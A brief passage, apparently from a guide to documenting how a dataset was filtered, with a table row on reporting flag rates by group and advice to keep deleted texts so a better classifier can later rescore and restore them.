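| Flag rates by group, with the harmless share of the deletions | They show whose text the filter removed | Not given |

Most of this takes almost no extra work, because the annotators produce the band counts anyway. Only the flag rates take much more. The builder should also keep a private copy of the deleted texts, so that if a better classifier appears, someone can score them again and restore the ones that should have stayed.
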